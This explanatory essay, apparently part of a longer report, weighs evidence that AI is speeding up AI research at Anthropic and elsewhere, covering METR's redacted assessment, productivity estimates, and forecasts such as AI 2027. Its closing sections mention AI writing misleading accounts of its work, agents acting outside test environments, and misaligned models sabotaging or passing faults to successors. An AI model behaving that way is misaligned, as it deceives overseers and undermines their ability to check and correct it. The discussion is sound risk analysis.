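Whether the missing skills would hold back the loop depends on how AI progress happens. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on well-defined measures. If nearly all of it is steady improvement, agents can already do a large part of what the loop needs. If much of it is open-ended research, human judgement could become the sort of bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

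Few experiments let the AI choose the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* did so in five runs, but its reviewers were two other AI models, which saw the finished papers but not the code or data. AI reviewers can be too generous. Kirgis and colleagues' agents consulted outside tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

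Even good results on problem selection might not be conclusive. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion article to the study by Kirgis and colleagues, warns of bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because another one is currently limiting progress. It gives the example of the practice environments where models now learn by trial and error, whose importance wasn't clear until they turned out to be useful.

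The largest gap is that almost all these experiments end after an agent improves something once, so they don't show what happens in later rounds. A partial exception is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, the system keeps the agents that do well on programming tests and lets them produce further versions, so its improvements build on one another. But the agents rewrite only the harness around a language model, and parts of the search process also stay fixed, so the gains could soon run out, as Ord expects in such cases.

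A full test would have one model help build its successor, have the successor help build a third, and check whether the second improvement was larger than the first. It would also need a comparison in which people did the same work without AI, since a new model can be better simply because its developers bought more chips. METR's pilot provides part of the evidence by showing that people work faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, but it can't show how much of Fable 5's advantage came from earlier models' help in building it. AI companies hold the records that could be used to work that out.

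## Measurements of AI-assisted research inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish some of their measurements of AI-assisted research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code accepted into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI.

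None of these numbers measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which is what the feedback loop depends on.

### Code volume and research judgement

The share of code written by AI is the least informative of these measurements. If coding is half of researchers' work, AI that wrote all the code instantly would at most double their output. OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months is also weak evidence, because it measures how much researchers use AI rather than how much they gain from it.

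The eightfold rise in code is closer to a measure of output, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code can pass its tests and still be poor. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. AI also makes it worth doing jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic did not save four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on it.

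Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, where agents did worst in outside experiments. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise between the two models is more informative, although it depends on one version of Claude grading others.

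### What a fourfold gain would mean

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three things people can mean by "four times as productive". The first is that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, which Redwood Research calls a fourfold serial acceleration. The second is that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because of duplicated work. The third is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if much of that work wasn't worth doing by hand.

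Anthropic's poll covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so it avoids part of the last problem. It is still unclear whether a fourfold gain is equivalent to staff working four times as fast or to having four times as many staff.

Redwood Research estimates that a true fourfold serial acceleration would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. It assumes that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so staff who work four times faster with the same compute speed up research on algorithms by about 2.15 times. The overall speedup is smaller because Redwood Research attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. It thought a fourfold serial acceleration very unlikely, however, and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55.

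Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated productivity from the amount of code produced instead of from the poll. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest economic model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The overall productivity gain hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a fairly poor substitute, researchers spend most of the time they save on other things. If coding then takes up only 17% of their time, AI must have made it about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and they are about 2.7 times as productive overall. If coding is a good substitute, they spend more of their time on it. If it takes up 83% of their time, AI must have made it only about five times faster to produce the same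 amount of code, and they are about 2.9 times as productive overall.

The quality of the code makes much more difference. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary, and that about half of it might have very little value. If so, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the researchers would be only about 1.6 times as productive, close to Redwood Research's guess. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagree.

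The table puts each estimate through Redwood Research's formula.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Research on algorithms | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (median answer in the poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The exponents are guesses too. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

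The poll is the weakest of these sources. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than its staff reported, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. But code volume also has a large error, and neither method measures the models the research produces.

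### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure Anthropic's models directly. Its staff examined the company's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to do so.

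Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale so that a model can have a score without taking every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's method, describes an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

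METR's main analysis estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. It dates each model by when it became available to most employees, which let it include models that Anthropic had never released. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which, at METR's ratio, implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

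The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the hardest tasks are assumed to lie further apart on the scale, solving them counts as more progress, and the recent slope gets steeper.

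When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR also considered whether Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR didn't determine which explanation was right, so the 1.4 figure deserves nearly as much attention as the widely reported 1.9.

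The rise could also have been a single jump. Mythos Preview seems to have been a larger kind of model than its predecessors, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that progress might slow again once Anthropic's training compute returned to its trend. METR found that newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Both explanations can be partly right, since the same commenter found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger.

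### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but had to rely on judgement to assess other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. A new training method could also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. To allow for this, Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to other models.

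METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

If progress went from one unit a year to two, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then Anthropic would have made 1.2 units without AI, which means AI multiplied progress by about 1.7. Under Redwood Research's formula, researchers would need to work about three and a half times faster to achieve that, more than twice Redwood's guess for Mythos Preview. Either AI became much more useful within months, or at least one of these estimates is wrong.

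In informal Slack polls in October, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, on average. METR considered these polls very loose evidence. If staff really did work 12 times as fast, overall progress would be almost three times as fast by the same formula, which is at the edge of what METR considered believable. A shortage of compute could explain part of the gap between individual speed-up and overall progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

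### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

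METR could publish the benchmark ratios, though it identified some of the models only by number. Readers mostly can't examine the evidence that led METR from ratios between 1.1 and 2.9 to a judgement of about two, and the people who did see that evidence found much of it ambiguous. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

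Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would speed up its rivals. But it means companies have the most reason to hide the most useful evidence about the feedback loop.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a document stating that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already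 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate has another limit that would remain even if Anthropic published everything. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but the experiments with AI researchers found the largest weaknesses in choosing what to try and when to give up. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at tasks that a computer can grade while improving more slowly at the work that still needs people.

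### Public records of discoveries

If AI speeds up discovery in general, some of the effect should appear outside AI companies. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to plot discoveries over time in several fields and looked for changes in slope. By August 2026, the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count objectively. The discovery of optimisations, such as better algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

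The result for optimisations is the most relevant to the feedback loop, but it is only weak evidence against a strong one. Companies publish security flaws so that others can fix them, whereas a faster way to train a model is more valuable if kept secret. METR notes that AI companies may well be making discoveries they don't disclose. The public record might therefore be flat even if algorithms inside the companies were improving quickly.

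Counting discoveries also doesn't measure how many are put to use. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding them. The bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to fixing them. AI research could meet a similar limit if AI produces ideas or code faster than people can check them. Anthropic expects code review to become such a bottleneck if human reviewers can't keep up.

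### Whether each speed-up causes a larger one

The company data make it likely that AI now helps Anthropic improve its models faster, at least on well-specified tasks. They do not show runaway feedback, because a single doubling of the pace could be followed by either a levelling off or continued acceleration. Suppose the pace rose from 15 points a year to 29, entirely because of AI. If the extra 14 points a year led to a further rise of 7, then 3.5 and so on, the pace would level off at 43 points a year. If they instead led to a rise of 17, and that to one of 20, the process would be running away.

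Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages, in which more capable AI does more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. Davidson, a co-author of *Rebooting the singularity*, now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because moderate gains in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. He also revised his view of the third stage upwards, because some recent progress came from advances, such as reinforcement learning, that made improvement easier.

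He changed his mind least about the second stage. A doubling driven by labour counts against the view that scarce compute stops extra researchers from achieving anything, one reading of Whitfill and Wu's data. But compute could still become a bottleneck later. The doubling also doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not continued growth, and some new algorithms may work only because companies keep training larger models. The inference also depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration.

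According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence that the next year could be faster than the last. It doesn't establish that the loop's gain is above one, because a loop with a gain below one dies away without hitting an obstacle. Forecasts that extrapolate from METR's figures, such as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), depend on the acceleration compounding.

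In its document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that even if AI had helped produce the model's unusually large improvement, the AI responsible was an earlier model rather than Mythos Preview itself. Redwood Research thought this argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up even more. That expectation is reasonable, but the extra help might not produce a larger improvement in the next model, because improvements may be getting harder to find.

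To measure the feedback loop, a company would have to follow it through at least three generations of models. It could randomly assign its researchers the newest model or the previous one for ordinary projects, and measure how much faster the work went with the newest. It would then need to estimate how much of the next model's improvement came from the extra research. This would be easier with a small team on a fixed compute budget, because its progress could not come from buying more hardware.

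The company would also have to record when each model became available to staff. If the improvements stayed the same size but arrived after eight months, then six, then four, progress would be speeding up.

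## Interviews, forecasts and written scenarios

No company has published a record of the feedback loop across several generations of models, so much of the debate about where it is heading relies on expert judgement. Researchers have collected these judgements in interviews and surveys, and a few forecasters have written dated scenarios of the whole process.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

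Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it makes other AI risks worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited compute, so at least 11 people considered automated research one of the top risks despite having these doubts. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

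Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Companies attract believers and need investors, and academics earn respect by criticising, so each group has reasons to lean the way it does. But the company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models.

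The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of how many AI researchers share the concern, though the interviews are better evidence of why they do or don't. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part, so the true share among those invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of those 157. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven because they had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. The interviewer also asked about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway AI research, before asking about intelligence explosions and risks, and described it to anyone who hadn't read it. Claude then sorted the answers used in the paper's charts, including the one on risk.

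### A pilot survey of forecasts

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities instead. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in predicting world events. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute.

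| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

When the superforecasters and experts supposed that AI could do month-long research projects, most of their disagreement about acceleration disappeared. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Perhaps the experts expected such AI anyway, or thought that something else would limit progress.

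The extreme events included a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The two groups' forecasts for these events stayed far apart even when METR asked them to assume progress had become ten times as fast. Superforecasters doubted that AI could have such effects so quickly, because of physical barriers and human intervention. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about the second step of the general claim, from acceleration to danger, than about the first.

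The median of eight experts' answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so it can shift if one person changes their mind. Participants also differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, and some seem to have understood the questions differently. METR calls the results only suggestive. The first question will resolve fairly soon, since the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. If effective compute grows at twice its old pace in 2027, it will have to grow at four times the old pace in 2028 for that period to count.

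### Cotra's extrapolation

Forecasters could extrapolate from METR's later estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in that study or see the unredacted report, first calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. AI capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If compute for experiments matters as much as labour, labour productivity must have risen by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times its earlier level.

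Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the gain is now about tenfold. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but far above the 3.5-fold figure that Redwood Research's simpler formula implies for the part of the speed-up due to AI.

The statistician Häggström (2026) quotes Cotra's forecast in full in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year's worth of progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to doubling its pace. At the doubled pace, Cotra reasons, the next doubling should take six months, the one after that three months, the next six weeks, and so on. These times add up to one year, by the end of which capability would in theory be infinite. Cotra expects software to reach a limit first, but one far above today's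 AI, and so predicts "extreme superintelligence within a year".

This is the same series as in Solomonoff's singularity, and it assumes that the acceleration compounds, meaning that each doubling of the pace needs no more progress than the last. METR has observed only one doubling, which isn't enough to tell whether the next will need more. The table keeps Cotra's method but changes that assumption.

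| Progress needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Next three doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5 | infinite after 1 year |
| 1.5 times as much | 9, 6.8, 5.1 | infinite after 3 years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 | pace doubles every year |
| 3 times as much | 18, 27, 40.5 | pace rises ever more slowly |

The one-year date is therefore fragile. The prediction of a large acceleration is less fragile, because even if each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, after three years AI research will be going 16 times as fast as it used to.

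Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, which Häggström takes as an admission that the model is oversimplified. Cotra still takes the result seriously because it isn't clear whether a more realistic model would give an earlier or later date. One reason to expect a later date is that training a leading model can take three months, while the extrapolation would require the pace to double in six weeks within ten months.

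Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from METR's report. He became convinced that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after that. "It could still go either way," he writes. He thinks scarce compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace. With a cap of four times, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would still take only three months.

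### AI 2027 as a set of dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the general idea of a feedback loop into a story with dates and numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts, and later added a second, more hopeful ending.

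In the scenario, AI begins 2027 carrying out research tasks under human direction. It then runs open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. When the writers published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates were later.

The scenario has dates, so people can check it, unlike a bare statement that AI research might run away. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found in February 2026 that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July the figure was about 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

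Some of the grades depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace that the scenario's model had implied.

The prediction that matters most for the feedback loop is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February that speed-up was behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and that its help had reached the level they first estimated only by the end of the year.

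Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's report that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up the scenario reaches about five months later. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. The new assessment relies heavily on METR's judgement. If the total speed-up is only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears.

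Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Unlike Cotra's forecast, this one doesn't depend on compounding. One of their methods extends the recent trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still reaches that level by the end of 2027. Another takes their existing model, keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027. The second result deserves less confidence, because the model gave METR's estimate such a low probability that the model itself may be wrong. They looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

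Forecasters who accept that AI progress has sped up still disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

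### How well earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

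Forecasters have done better on some questions. Epoch AI found that the median predictions in a survey about 2025 were close on most benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the economy or employment by now.

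Superforecasters' poor record on AI capabilities is a reason to doubt the 8% chance they gave a threefold acceleration in METR's pilot. It is a weaker reason to doubt their low estimates for social upheaval, because most forecasters correctly predicted slow economic effects. But nobody has yet seen how society changes after a threefold acceleration, so their record on that question is also short.

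Simply moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake. Many of the errors Todd counts arose because forecasters weren't sure the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so dozens of missed benchmark predictions may reflect a single misjudgment of that trend. None of the forecasts he scored was about whether feedback would run away or whether that would be dangerous.

People have also been overconfident in their forecasts. The computer scientist Carlini asked readers questions about AI progress and had them give ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. This is a reason to read "within a year" as the middle of a wide range, even when a forecaster gives no range.

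### Agreement based on the same evidence

By late November 2026, several well-informed people had moved their forecasts earlier at about the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026), who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030. According to Häggström, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. Patel and Shlegeris both cite METR's report, as do Cotra and the *AI 2027* forecasters, and Shlegeris also refers readers to Cotra. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a primer for the public, cites METR, Cotra, Todd and the *AI 2027* team.

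Suppose five forecasters each have independent evidence with a 30% chance of being misleading. The chance that all five are misled is about one in 400. If all five use the same evidence, that chance is 30%. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the forecasters can't check that material themselves.

They also read one another's drafts. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks all three. Such comments probably improve each forecast but also make shared blind spots more likely. The 2025 interviews were not fully independent either, since several participants cited METR's time horizons.

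Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil know the same evidence but gave different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, who expects full automation only around 2040, put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to call for a serious plan. That range is a reasonable starting point for someone without a view of their own, though it comes from only two people and reasonable estimates could fall outside it.

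The forecasts that state their assumptions are the easiest to correct. Cotra's sequence, for example, has the pace of progress doubling again by about May 2027. If that doubling takes much longer, the later dates in the sequence will be wrong too.

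## Why faster progress could be dangerous

The experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot survey disagreed much more about how rapid AI progress would affect society than about whether it would happen. Ord thinks such progress might be extremely dangerous, mainly because the things that create risk would speed up more than the things that reduce it. AI capabilities would outpace safety research, careful deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. If everything sped up by the same factor instead, people would be about as well prepared for each new model as they are now.

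### Safeguards that take calendar time

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to develop. Half of that time is coding and analysis, which AI can speed up tenfold, and the other half is trials and negotiations, which take as long as before. The safeguard now takes 6.6 months, six for the slow half and 0.6 for the fast half. But if AI progress also runs ten times faster, AI advances as much in those 6.6 months as it would have in 5.5 years at the old pace, compared with one year's worth of progress during the original 12 months.

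| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Time the safeguard takes | AI progress meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 10 years |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
| 75% | 3.9 months | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 2.3 months | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 1.3 months | 1.1 years |
| All | 1.2 months | 1 year |

Suppose AI progress becomes ten times faster, but AI speeds up only half the work on a safeguard that used to take a year. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take six months, enough time for five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Better tools for the fast half would therefore help little. It would help more to shorten the slow half or to start earlier. Even if AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, almost twice as much progress would happen before the safeguard was ready as when the work took a year at the old pace.

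A milder version of this problem may already exist. If progress moves at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, and half the work on a safeguard that would normally take a year also goes twice as fast, the safeguard would take nine months. In that time, AI would make as much progress as it would have made in a year and a half at the earlier pace.

The best real example comes from biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could keep pace with each other. But human procedures can still slow defenders, and Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws soon found them faster than people could fix them.

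Nobody has measured what share of the work on real safeguards could be sped up by AI, so the table can't show how far behind they would fall. Some safeguards also last longer than others. Checks on who can buy synthetic DNA might still be useful several generations of AI later, whereas a filter designed around one model's weaknesses might not work on the next one.

### Fewer people checking the work

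As AI does more of the research, people see less of it. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues worry that people could lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them.

When AI produces changes faster than people can check them, a smaller share gets checked. If a team can carefully check 100 changes a week, and AI raises the number of changes from 200 to 2,000 a week, the share that people check falls from half to one in twenty.

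The evidence for lost expertise is weaker. Many programmers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI, but that doesn't show they had forgotten how. Skills usually fade over years, but an intelligence explosion would take months. A more likely problem is that AI systems would move on to methods that researchers had never learned.

Companies could have AI check the work instead. If one model misses 10% of faults and a second, independent model misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. But if the second model misses the same faults as the first, all 10% get through. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment show why a company can't trust an AI's account of its own work without checking it.

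### Faults passed on to successors

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents at several companies acted outside their test environments during 2026. A misaligned system that helps build the next one could pass on its faults, and Ord warns that a single such system might deliberately corrupt all later ones.

Faster progress lets a hidden fault spread to more models before anyone discovers it. Suppose a fault takes a year to discover. If a company builds a new model every six months, the fault could have reached two successors by then. If it builds one every month, the fault could have reached twelve. Going back to the last sound model would then mean giving up the improvements in all of those models, which a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to do.

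Researchers have found that a misaligned model can sometimes pass on its misalignment through training data that looks harmless, even after the data is filtered. An AI could therefore plausibly misalign its successors, but to secretly control their aims, it would have to reliably instil aims of its choosing, which Salib considers harder than self-improvement and which human researchers can't yet do. Accidental faults and simple sabotage don't require that skill. An unintended and unnoticed flaw thus seems more likely than a deliberate takeover of the whole line of models, at least at first.

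### Larger jumps between models

If training a leading model still takes three months while research goes ten times faster, each new model will be ahead of the last by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, instead of three months. Ord argues that larger jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

Developers do learn from such failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write better tests. If the model had been two and a half years more advanced, the same kinds of failure might have done serious damage before anyone could learn from them.

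Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

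Large jumps aren't inevitable, though. A company can test a model partway through training or release weaker versions first. Improvements after the main training run would also come in many small steps. People would then get more warnings, but less time to act on each. The warnings would help only if stronger systems failed in ways similar to weaker ones.

### Small leads that become decisive

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress becomes ten times faster and the follower is still four months behind, the leader's software would be about 470 times as efficient.

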